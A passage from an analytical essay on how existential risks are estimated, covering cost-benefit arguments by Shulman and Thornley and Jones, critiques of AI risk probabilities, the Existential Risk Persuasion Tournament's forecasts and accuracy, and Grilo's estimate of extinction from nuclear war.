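Experts may also withhold frightening estimates, or others may ignore the ones they share. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials, so they relied on their judgement, which NASA dismissed. The case shows that officials can wrongly discount a warning because it lacks firm numbers. People remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, so it can't show how often officials make this mistake.

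Scientific norms may also lead to underestimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* opens with Carl Sagan's rule that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. Scientists who follow this rule will publish a reassuring result on evidence they would consider too weak for an alarming one. This may help prevent panic, but it would make the average published figure too low.

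How much this matters probably depends on who makes the estimates. As Ord and colleagues note, advocates of an experiment hope to find it safe, while protesters hope to find it dangerous. Physicists did most of the work on collider safety, and many of them wanted the machines to run. Much of the work on human extinction comes from people who already worry about it. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't show how likely its abilities are to kill everyone.

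### How much the chance of error can add

The chance that an argument is wrong limits how low a risk estimate can reasonably be. Someone who estimates a risk at one in a trillion must think that the chance of a serious flaw in their argument, multiplied by the risk in that case, is no more than one in a trillion. Few arguments about nuclear war, climate change or disease are good enough to justify that.

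The probability of a flaw also limits how much it can add to the risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw adds at most 0.1 percentage points, even if a flaw would mean certain catastrophe. Raising the risk from almost zero to 3 per cent would take something like a 10 per cent chance of a flaw and a 30 per cent risk if there is one, and the 30 per cent would need its own evidence.

For AI and engineered pandemics, nobody has a safety argument nearly as strong as the one for colliders. A weak argument is likely to be flawed, so the formula gives roughly the risk people would have assumed without it.

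Ord and colleagues recognise that arguments for high estimates can also be wrong. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 10 per cent, but there is an even chance that it is flawed and the risk is only 0.1 per cent. The right estimate is then about 5 per cent. This doubt halves the high estimate, whereas a much smaller doubt multiplied the collider estimate by 100,000.

Raising a risk figure this way may do little to raise the cost-effectiveness of prevention. A stockpile of food for use after a nuclear war, for example, protects people only from famine. If the extra risk comes from an effect of the war that nobody has thought of, the stockpile may not reduce it at all. Leaving a collider switched off, by contrast, removes the danger no matter what mistake the safety report contains.

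## The case for setting long-run value aside

Some writers would avoid the dispute about the distant future and use standard cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on prevention, as governments do for things like road safety. Grilo, for example, has proposed judging work on nuclear war this way.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the fullest case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025). They address it to longtermists, but they think longtermism is a poor guide for a democratic government. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And if the loss were that great, a government ought to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and most citizens would stop supporting it. Cost-benefit analysis is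 much more familiar, because American agencies have had to apply it to major regulations since the Reagan administration.

### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley's argument for the United States has six steps:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Humanity might recover from one, so this covers more than existential catastrophe.
2. For the next hundred years they adopt Ord's figures of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. (The last is fifty times his estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.) If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent.
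3. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 5 of the world's 9 billion people, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one this decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
4. They propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. The items add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, and they allow for up to $400 billion.
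5. They assume that the programme lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. In other words, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds like ours.
6. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

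The programme's benefit is therefore at least 1.6 times its cost. About four-fifths of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if we ignored everyone born later.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. Neither estimate of the benefit includes foreigners' lives or smaller disasters.

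Shulman and Thornley also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures would pass the cost-benefit test and later measures would have less risk left to remove. For example, if two measures would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. They don't estimate how large the remaining gap would be. Shelters that a few survivors could use to rebuild civilisation would fail the ordinary cost-benefit test, but Shulman and Thornley would let citizens fund them out of concern for the future, so long-run value would count only as far as voters are willing to pay for it. At $5 a year each, Americans would provide $1.65 billion a year.

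### If the risk is lower

The 17 per cent never enters the final multiplication. Its role is to make a cut of 0.1 points look modest, since that is only 5.4 per cent of a 1.85 per cent risk. If the risk were ten times lower, the same cut would have to remove more than half of the danger. If it were a hundred times lower, there wouldn't be 0.1 points to remove. A fairer test is to assume that the programme removes the same proportion of the risk, however large the risk is:

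| Risk of global catastrophe this decade | Benefit with cautious inputs | Benefit with preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% (as assumed) | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.185% (10 times lower) | $65 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.0185% (100 times lower) | $6.5 billion | $81 billion |

The cautious version stops justifying a cost of $400 billion once the risk is 1.6 times lower than assumed, and the preferred version stops once it is 20 times lower. Shulman and Thornley write that their estimates needn't be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. That is fair for the preferred inputs, which still justify the cost if the risk is a tenth of what they assume. But if it is a hundredth, neither version justifies the cost, and even a programme that removed the entire risk would be worth only about $300 billion on their preferred values.

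Thorstad's estimate of existential risk is about a hundred times lower than Ord's, but he need not reject the whole programme. Biosecurity accounts for 94 per cent of the itemised cost, and Shulman and Thornley have a separate argument for that part. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion the biosecurity measures cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented, though it assumes that the measures would prevent about a fifth of such pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley consider easy but don't demonstrate.

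The case for the nuclear measures doesn't depend on a high risk of extinction either. They would cost at most $10 billion. If they removed 5.4 per cent of the risk of full-scale war, they would be worth about $180 billion with the cautious inputs, assuming that such a war would kill 5 billion people.

The AI measures depend most on a disputed probability. They cost at most $10 billion, and if they removed the same 5.4 per cent of the risk, they would be worth about $370 billion. They would still be worth more than $10 billion if the AI risk were ten times lower, but not if it were a hundred times lower.

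In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result by a different method. He asks what share of its income a purely selfish generation should spend on reducing the risk from AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year. In his baseline model, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a year's national income would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for those ten years.

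Halving the risk to 0.5 per cent lowers this to 8.3 per cent of income. Under his formula, the best amount to spend falls to zero when the risk is about 0.25 per cent. A fourfold error in the probability can therefore change the result from one of the largest programmes in history to no programme. This sudden drop depends on his assumption that the first dollars do little good. If a few cheap precautions would remove much of the danger, they would be worth buying at a far lower risk.

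Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of them and at least 1 per cent of income in about two-thirds. These results favour spending partly because he drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2 per cent, so only one simulation in twenty had a risk below 0.1 per cent. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't give the exact number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model gives no reason to agree if you think the risk is 1 in 10,000.

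### A donor's comparison

Spending to reduce existential risk is harder to justify for a donor than for a government, which will pay millions of dollars to save a life. If Shulman and Thornley's programme costs $400 billion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With their preferred figure of 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. Both costs are well below what an American agency will pay, but a donor can save lives for a fraction of either through GiveWell's charities.

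AI safety research does better in one published comparison of causes, which also counts only people alive now. Its author took Ord's 10 per cent for AI risk and a hope that $3 billion, spent at $100 million a year for thirty years, would remove one-hundredth of it. These are the figures of the imaginary $3 billion programme. With 8 billion people alive:

**$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life saved**

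The comparison used a figure of $4,500 per life for GiveWell's charities, twelve times this cost. The more recent averages in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life, between nine and fifteen times this cost.

The result depends only on the product of the risk and the share removed, so a twelvefold cut in that product eliminates the advantage. The advantage disappears if AI risk is 0.83 per cent, or if it is 3.3 per cent and the money removes a quarter of 1 per cent of that risk. Neither change would look extreme to someone who doubts Ord's figure. If the risk is a hundred times lower, saving a life costs $37,500, more than eight times GiveWell's $4,500.

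The share of the risk removed is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. The hoped-for 1 per cent was a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and the comparison's author couldn't tell whether it meant one-hundredth of the risk or a full percentage point. The second reading would make the cost $37.50. One commenter thought that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk might be very cost-effective but that later donations would probably do 10 to 100 times less good. That drop alone could eliminate the twelvefold advantage.

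For engineered pandemics, the author began with a published estimate that spending $250 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. Combined with Ord's 3 per cent estimate of that risk, this gives a cost of $104,167 per life. Because the spending estimate was described in its source as conservative, the author instead used $1,000 per life, from the optimistic end of a wide range. This cut the cost per life about a hundredfold and moved pandemic work from far worse than malaria nets to several times better. The author concluded that all these causes were roughly comparable, to within a factor of 10 or 100, and that people may need to care about future generations to strongly prefer work on existential risk.

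### Whether policy should use a probability at all

Even with long-run value set aside, an estimate of existential risk is still a probability that nobody knows how to check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good record of personal judgement. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases, and there is no trusted theory from which to derive its probability.

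A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises someone who overstates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports one below 1 per cent. On a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that she was worse than a rival without this habit. They add that the same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to choose the high end of her range. This second point is weaker than it sounds because, as their own footnote explains, the rule rewards her for reporting the average of her range, which is also what a cost-benefit analysis needs.

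Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate political objection. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they couldn't reasonably reject, and that a guess doesn't meet that standard. The objection still applies if a cost-benefit analysis ignores future generations, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk seems to justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

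In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that this last claim is itself a forecast. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of risk estimates the preferred policies suit. People who decline to give numbers still have some model of what will happen, but one that others can't examine. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that if policies should do good when the risk is negligible, they should also do good when it is high.

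With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, their programme is worth $400 billion if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe this decade. A government that rejects it as poor value is acting as though the chance is lower, even if no official has stated one. The government doesn't need a precise estimate to make this decision, only a view on whether the chance is above or below 1 in 1,600. It could also reject the programme for reasons unrelated to probability, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about legitimacy.

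Stating a risk as a number can also expose mistakes that a word like "negligible" would hide. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million. This person also thinks a severe AI-enabled cyberattack has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it did. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

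Giving a range may be more honest than giving a single figure. Lohn (2026), writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a six-sided die with one star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. If a policy is worth adopting across the whole range, nobody has to agree on a point within it. But ranges for AI risk are so wide that many policies will be worth adopting at one end but not the other.

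Cost-benefit analysis gives people a reason to narrow those ranges. Even a thousandfold overestimate of AI risk didn't change the donor's choice in the long-run calculation, but when only present people count, a twelvefold overestimate is enough to make the donor switch back to malaria nets. However, advocates also gain more by exaggerating, because doubling the risk estimate doubles the benefit. In Thorstad's model of constant risk, doubling the estimate adds nothing to the value of removing a given fraction of the risk.

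## What forecasting tournaments and surveys show

A twelvefold error in a risk estimate can change where a donor's money should go, so it would help to know whether such estimates tend to be too high or too low. The closest thing to a record is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and posed 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of them were known.

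### How the tournament worked

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and had earned the label in a 2015 study or by doing very well in later tournaments. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that debated the answers and wrote down the best reasons for high and low figures. The tournament had four stages, and participants could revise their own forecasts until the end of October.

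Accuracy is hard to reward on a question about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring". Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the most accurate predictions got the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows the median chance of each by 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the AI figures from a post that the institute and Rose Hadshar wrote together, the nuclear figures from another post by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

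| Danger | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters put the total risk at 1 per cent, about a seventeenth of Ord's 1 in 6, though Ord's figure runs to 2120 and includes catastrophes that people survive. The superforecasters' total is also about six times Thorstad's rough 1 in 600. If we take superforecasters as a neutral standard, Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pathogens are probably too high, and Grilo's estimate of about 6 in a trillion per year for extinction from nuclear war is too low by a factor of more than a million.

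The institute's choice to report medians matters because, among participants who gave a figure above zero, the mean estimate of the annual risk of extinction from AI was about nine times the median. A minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean. Thorstad is wary of averages because of this effect.

The superforecasters' lower estimates didn't give them very different priorities. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these dangers, and only in the closing survey.

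Despite months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time only notes remained of the original reasoning, and another had wanted to set up calls instead of writing in threads. A third commenter reported that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence about how good the arguments were.

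The two groups' estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens moved further apart. Participants answered these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and did not debate them, because the institute's funders worried that discussion might generate dangerous ideas. The superforecasters' median for extinction fell by about a factor of ten between the surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. But the experts' final median, 1 per cent, comes from only the 7 of 14 biorisk experts who completed the later survey.

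In a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute deliberately chose 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Because of how the participants were chosen, a gap that wide isn't typical.

### Why the experts gave higher figures

The experts may simply have known more. Nuclear war offers a rough test, because the Forecasting Research Institute published the median chance of extinction for several groups:

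| Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Experts in other fields | 44 | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| General existential-risk experts | 14 | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.7% |
| Public survey | 478 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Knowledge of nuclear weapons could explain about half of the gap between superforecasters and nuclear experts, measured in orders of magnitude. Experts in other fields gave 2.6 times the superforecasters' figure, and nuclear experts gave 2.9 times the figure from those other experts, so the other half of the gap was present even among experts who don't specialise in the subject. If knowledge explained the gap, nuclear experts should also stand out from people who study existential risk in general. They gave a slightly lower figure, but the groups were so small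 that the difference means little.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowing how much soot a burning city produces doesn't help anyone judge the risk from AI, so part of the difference between participants must come from a more general outlook. That outlook may be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has grounds to worry about all three.

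The pathogen forecasts give another reason to doubt the experts' knowledge, because the two groups' estimates of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of a hundred even though they largely agreed on the events that might lead to a disaster. By 2050, the biorisk experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, and the superforecasters expected 0.68. For attacks with biological weapons on that scale, the experts expected 3.4 and the superforecasters 2. The experts' median for attacks killing at least 100,000 was zero, below the superforecasters' figure. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for particular routes. Or the experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

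The evidence of selection is clearer. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Eight of the 14 biorisk experts were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field. One commenter thought that experts willing to spend months on an unusual project were probably more open than their colleagues to unorthodox beliefs. But ties to effective altruism can't explain everything, since the nuclear experts' estimate was more than five times Ord's.

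The superforecasters were also an unusual group. They had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, where predicting little change is often safest. This habit may make them too slow to believe that something unprecedented could happen.

The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people would be. Karger and colleagues think this pattern best fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when a wrong forecast is unlikely to embarrass them soon.

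That may be right, but sincere and careful people could produce the same long-range forecasts. If you think AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable than it was in 2022, you have no reason to make unusual predictions about 2024. The lack of feedback protects sceptics too, because if AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to fault a superforecaster for putting the chance at 0.38 per cent.

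### Odds instead of percentages

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a passage in the full report about the public survey. When the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower, which would be like going from 2 per cent to 1 in 50 million.

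The percentage scale also seems to have affected the public's answers on nuclear war. The median was 1 per cent both by 2030 and by 2050, although the second period is several times as long. Many respondents may have treated 1 per cent as the smallest answer available. This supports Grilo's suspicion that people tend to answer between 1 and 99 per cent, at least among the public. It also weakens the support that specialists get from surveys in which ordinary Americans and Chinese put existential risk this century at 1 in 20 or more, if those surveys asked for percentages.

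An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be a thousand times weaker among superforecasters and still cut their estimates by a factor of a thousand. That would turn their 0.38 per cent for AI into about 1 in 260,000.

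The tournament's figures give some support to the employee's view. Using percentages, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, and the AI experts put it at 0.02 per cent, so neither group treated 1 per cent as the lowest possible answer. But this doesn't show that they would have given the same answers if asked for odds, and a follow-up with experts to check would be cheap compared with most research on existential risk.

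The experiment also doesn't show that answers given as percentages are too high. The same commenter observed that people usually see percentages in settings like elections, where most chances are between 5 and 95 per cent, and odds in settings like lotteries. Each format may lead people to give the kind of numbers they are used to seeing in it. The odds version apparently also included examples of very unlikely events, and another commenter suspected that these lowered the answers more than the odds format did. Either way, the public survey is very weak evidence about the size of the risk.

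### How accurate the forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

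For each danger, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero and not statistically significant. This is the most direct test so far of whether better forecasters give lower estimates of risk, and it does little to support either Thorstad or Ord.

An earlier measure had seemed to favour the sceptics, because people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure, only five people, put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for superforecasters as a whole. The institute and Hadshar cite evidence that this skill correlates with accuracy on short-range questions. They also point out that the superforecasters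 beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts with one another. The later scoring measured short-range accuracy directly, so it should count for more.

Both groups easily outperformed educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

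On AI, both groups expected too little progress. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
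| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four questions aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove the results on all of them. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by more like 2 or 4 to 1. If the questions were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

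On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

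In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a larger panel to forecast AI, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer questions roughly once a month.

### Fast progress and dangerous AI

People who underestimated the pace of AI didn't necessarily underestimate its danger. A survey at the end of the tournament helps to separate the two. Participants answered on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a change just as profound, arrives by 2070. The table compares their answers with the estimates they had given in the tournament without that assumption.

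| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, as forecast in the tournament | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Human extinction, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

When the superforecasters assumed that AGI will arrive by 2070, their estimate more than quadrupled, but it was still only half of the experts' unconditional estimate. Most of the disagreement remained, and it must be about what AGI would do or what people would do with it. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

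Faster AI progress may still increase the danger, since it leaves people less time to learn how to make AI safe. A deadline of 2070 doesn't capture this well, because an arrival in 2030 counts the same as one in 2070. Superforecasters who now expect AGI much sooner might reasonably raise their estimates above 1 per cent, but they can't work out by how much from the 38 questions.

It is also uncertain whether skill at short-range forecasting helps people predict extinction. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores by studying recent ones, or the number of nuclear warheads by assuming it will barely change. Neither method shows whether a few thousand people would survive an engineered plague. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in their ability to predict rare or unprecedented events.

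The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent, so if he has, that will be nine-to-one evidence in favour of the experts on the pace of AI. Humanity's survival until 2030 will be almost no evidence about who was right on extinction, because even the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by then at only 1 in 5,000.

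## Estimates of extinction from nuclear war

No one can check an extinction forecast against the outcome, so it helps when a forecaster sets out each step of the reasoning, as Grilo did for nuclear war in 2024. He put the chance that it drives humanity extinct at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about 6 in a trillion. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century is about 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 1.7 million times higher. Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction alone, and their figure was almost as far from Grilo's.

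Grilo's *Nuclear risk skepticism*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the calculation under the title "Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?" (tail risk being the risk of the most extreme outcomes). He multiplies three estimates for a typical year between 2025 and 2050:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detonates a nuclear weapon as an act of war | 1.31% | A forecast of 29% before 2050 on the site Metaculus |
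| The world then produces too little food | 4.22% | A million simulated wars |
| Humanity then dies out | 10⁻⁶ | The typical lifespan of a mammal species |

**0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰**

He made a separate estimate from records of combatants' deaths in past wars. Using 111 statistical models, he put the annual chance that any war kills everyone at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. He then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product, and got 5.93 × 10⁻¹².

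The first step is close to the historical record, since countries used nuclear weapons in war in only one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* collects estimates from 0.28 to 2.21 per cent a year, depending partly on what counts as a nuclear war. The danger may have grown since Grilo wrote. Nakamitsu (2026), speaking as the UN's disarmament chief in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, said she believed nuclear risk was at its highest level ever.

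But Grilo's low result comes mainly from the last step and from the averaging. The first two steps can't account for most of the gap between Grilo and Ord, because even if a nuclear war that ruined the world's harvests were certain to happen every year, the product of the three steps would be 10⁻⁶, a tenth of Ord's figure.

### Whether famine would kill everyone

Grilo bases the 10⁻⁶ estimate on how long a typical mammal species lasts, which is about a million years, so its chance of dying out in any one year is about one in a million. A commenter objected that this is the chance across all conditions, while the calculation should use the chance for a species that is running out of food. The commenter added that, by Grilo's reasoning, nuclear war poses no extra danger, because the risk of extinction is one in a million with or without it.

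Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals. In 2010, humans produced around 3,500 kilocalories of food per person per day. He thinks they would be about as safe as a random mammal species only if production fell below 1,910 kilocalories, his threshold for too little food.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The annual risk of one in a million is an average over good and bad years, and species presumably die out mostly in the bad ones. If every extinction happened during a disaster that strikes once in 10,000 years, each disaster would carry a 1 in 100 chance of extinction. On the other hand, humans may be better able to survive a disaster than other mammals, because they can plant different crops and ship grain across an ocean. The lifespan of mammal species is too crude a guide to show whether the probability should be higher or lower.

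Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the risk of extinction after a very severe one would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure. Grilo considers the two estimates compatible because Oman was considering a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Grilo's threshold for too little food is 84 million tonnes.

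There are good reasons to expect survivors. People wouldn't share food equally, so some would have enough even if the average fell too low to live on. If the world produced 1,000 kilocalories a day for each person, for example, everyone would starve if they shared it equally, because the body needs about 1,140 even at rest. Grilo also notes that, in the modelling he relies on, Australia's output of major crops and fish rises by 24 per cent in the second year of the worst nuclear winter. Forecasters in the tournament made similar points about New Zealand and the highlands of Papua New Guinea.

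If Grilo's first two steps are right, about 1 in 55 of these food crises would have to kill everyone for famine to account for Ord's estimate of 10⁻⁵ a year. Oman's highest guess for that fraction is about 180 times lower.

### Which average to use

The choice of average matters nearly as much as Oman's guess. The arithmetic mean of Grilo's two figures is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 47 times his answer, which is the geometric mean. Someone who thinks each figure is equally likely to be correct should use the arithmetic mean when deciding how to bet, because the higher figure accounts for almost all of the expected deaths. The geometric mean makes more sense for someone who regards both figures as noisy estimates and wants the most typical value.

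Grilo didn't handle every disagreement between estimates this way. For the amount of soot a bomb produces, he had two estimates 68 times apart. He fitted a skewed distribution to them and used its full range, which gave a mean slightly above the higher estimate. Applying the same method to his two extinction figures, which are about 8,700 times apart, would give a mean risk of more than one in ten million a year, over 20,000 times his published answer. That number isn't reliable either, because two points are too few to fit a distribution well. But it shows how much the result depends on a choice most readers would overlook.

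The estimate from past wars has its own weakness, because it depends on how quickly the chance of a war falls at death tolls far beyond any in the record. In one common power-law description of past wars, a war at least ten times as deadly is about 2.5 per cent as likely. If a war that kills 1 per cent of humanity happens once a century, there is about a 6 in a million chance each year of a war that kills everyone. Another researcher's power-law model gave an extinction risk of 0.01 per cent a year, more than a billion times Grilo's figure. Grilo fairly answers that nobody should adopt an estimate just because one model produces it, but his own figure depends on how he weighted models whose results differ this much.

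The table shows what happens as the assumptions change, with each row keeping the change before it.

| Calculation | Annual risk of extinction | Multiple of Grilo's figure |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean in place of geometric | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 47 |
| Famine estimate alone, without the estimate from past wars | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 93 |
| Oman's highest guess for the last step | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9,300 |
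| Ord's figure, for comparison | 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 million |

Grilo's estimate could therefore be several thousand times too low, and Ord's would still be more than a hundred times too high as an estimate of the risk of extinction by famine.

### Whether the figure is overconfident

One commenter asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on separate topics and expect to be wrong only once. Grilo thought the objection proved too much, because the human body is also complicated, yet the chance that somebody grows to a height of 10 metres is astronomically low.

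The commenter replied that we can measure billions of human bodies, but there has never been a full-scale nuclear war to study. A closer comparison would be estimating the chance that a human adult is 10 metres tall after seeing only a few thousand monkeys (conventional wars) and one human infant (the Second World War).

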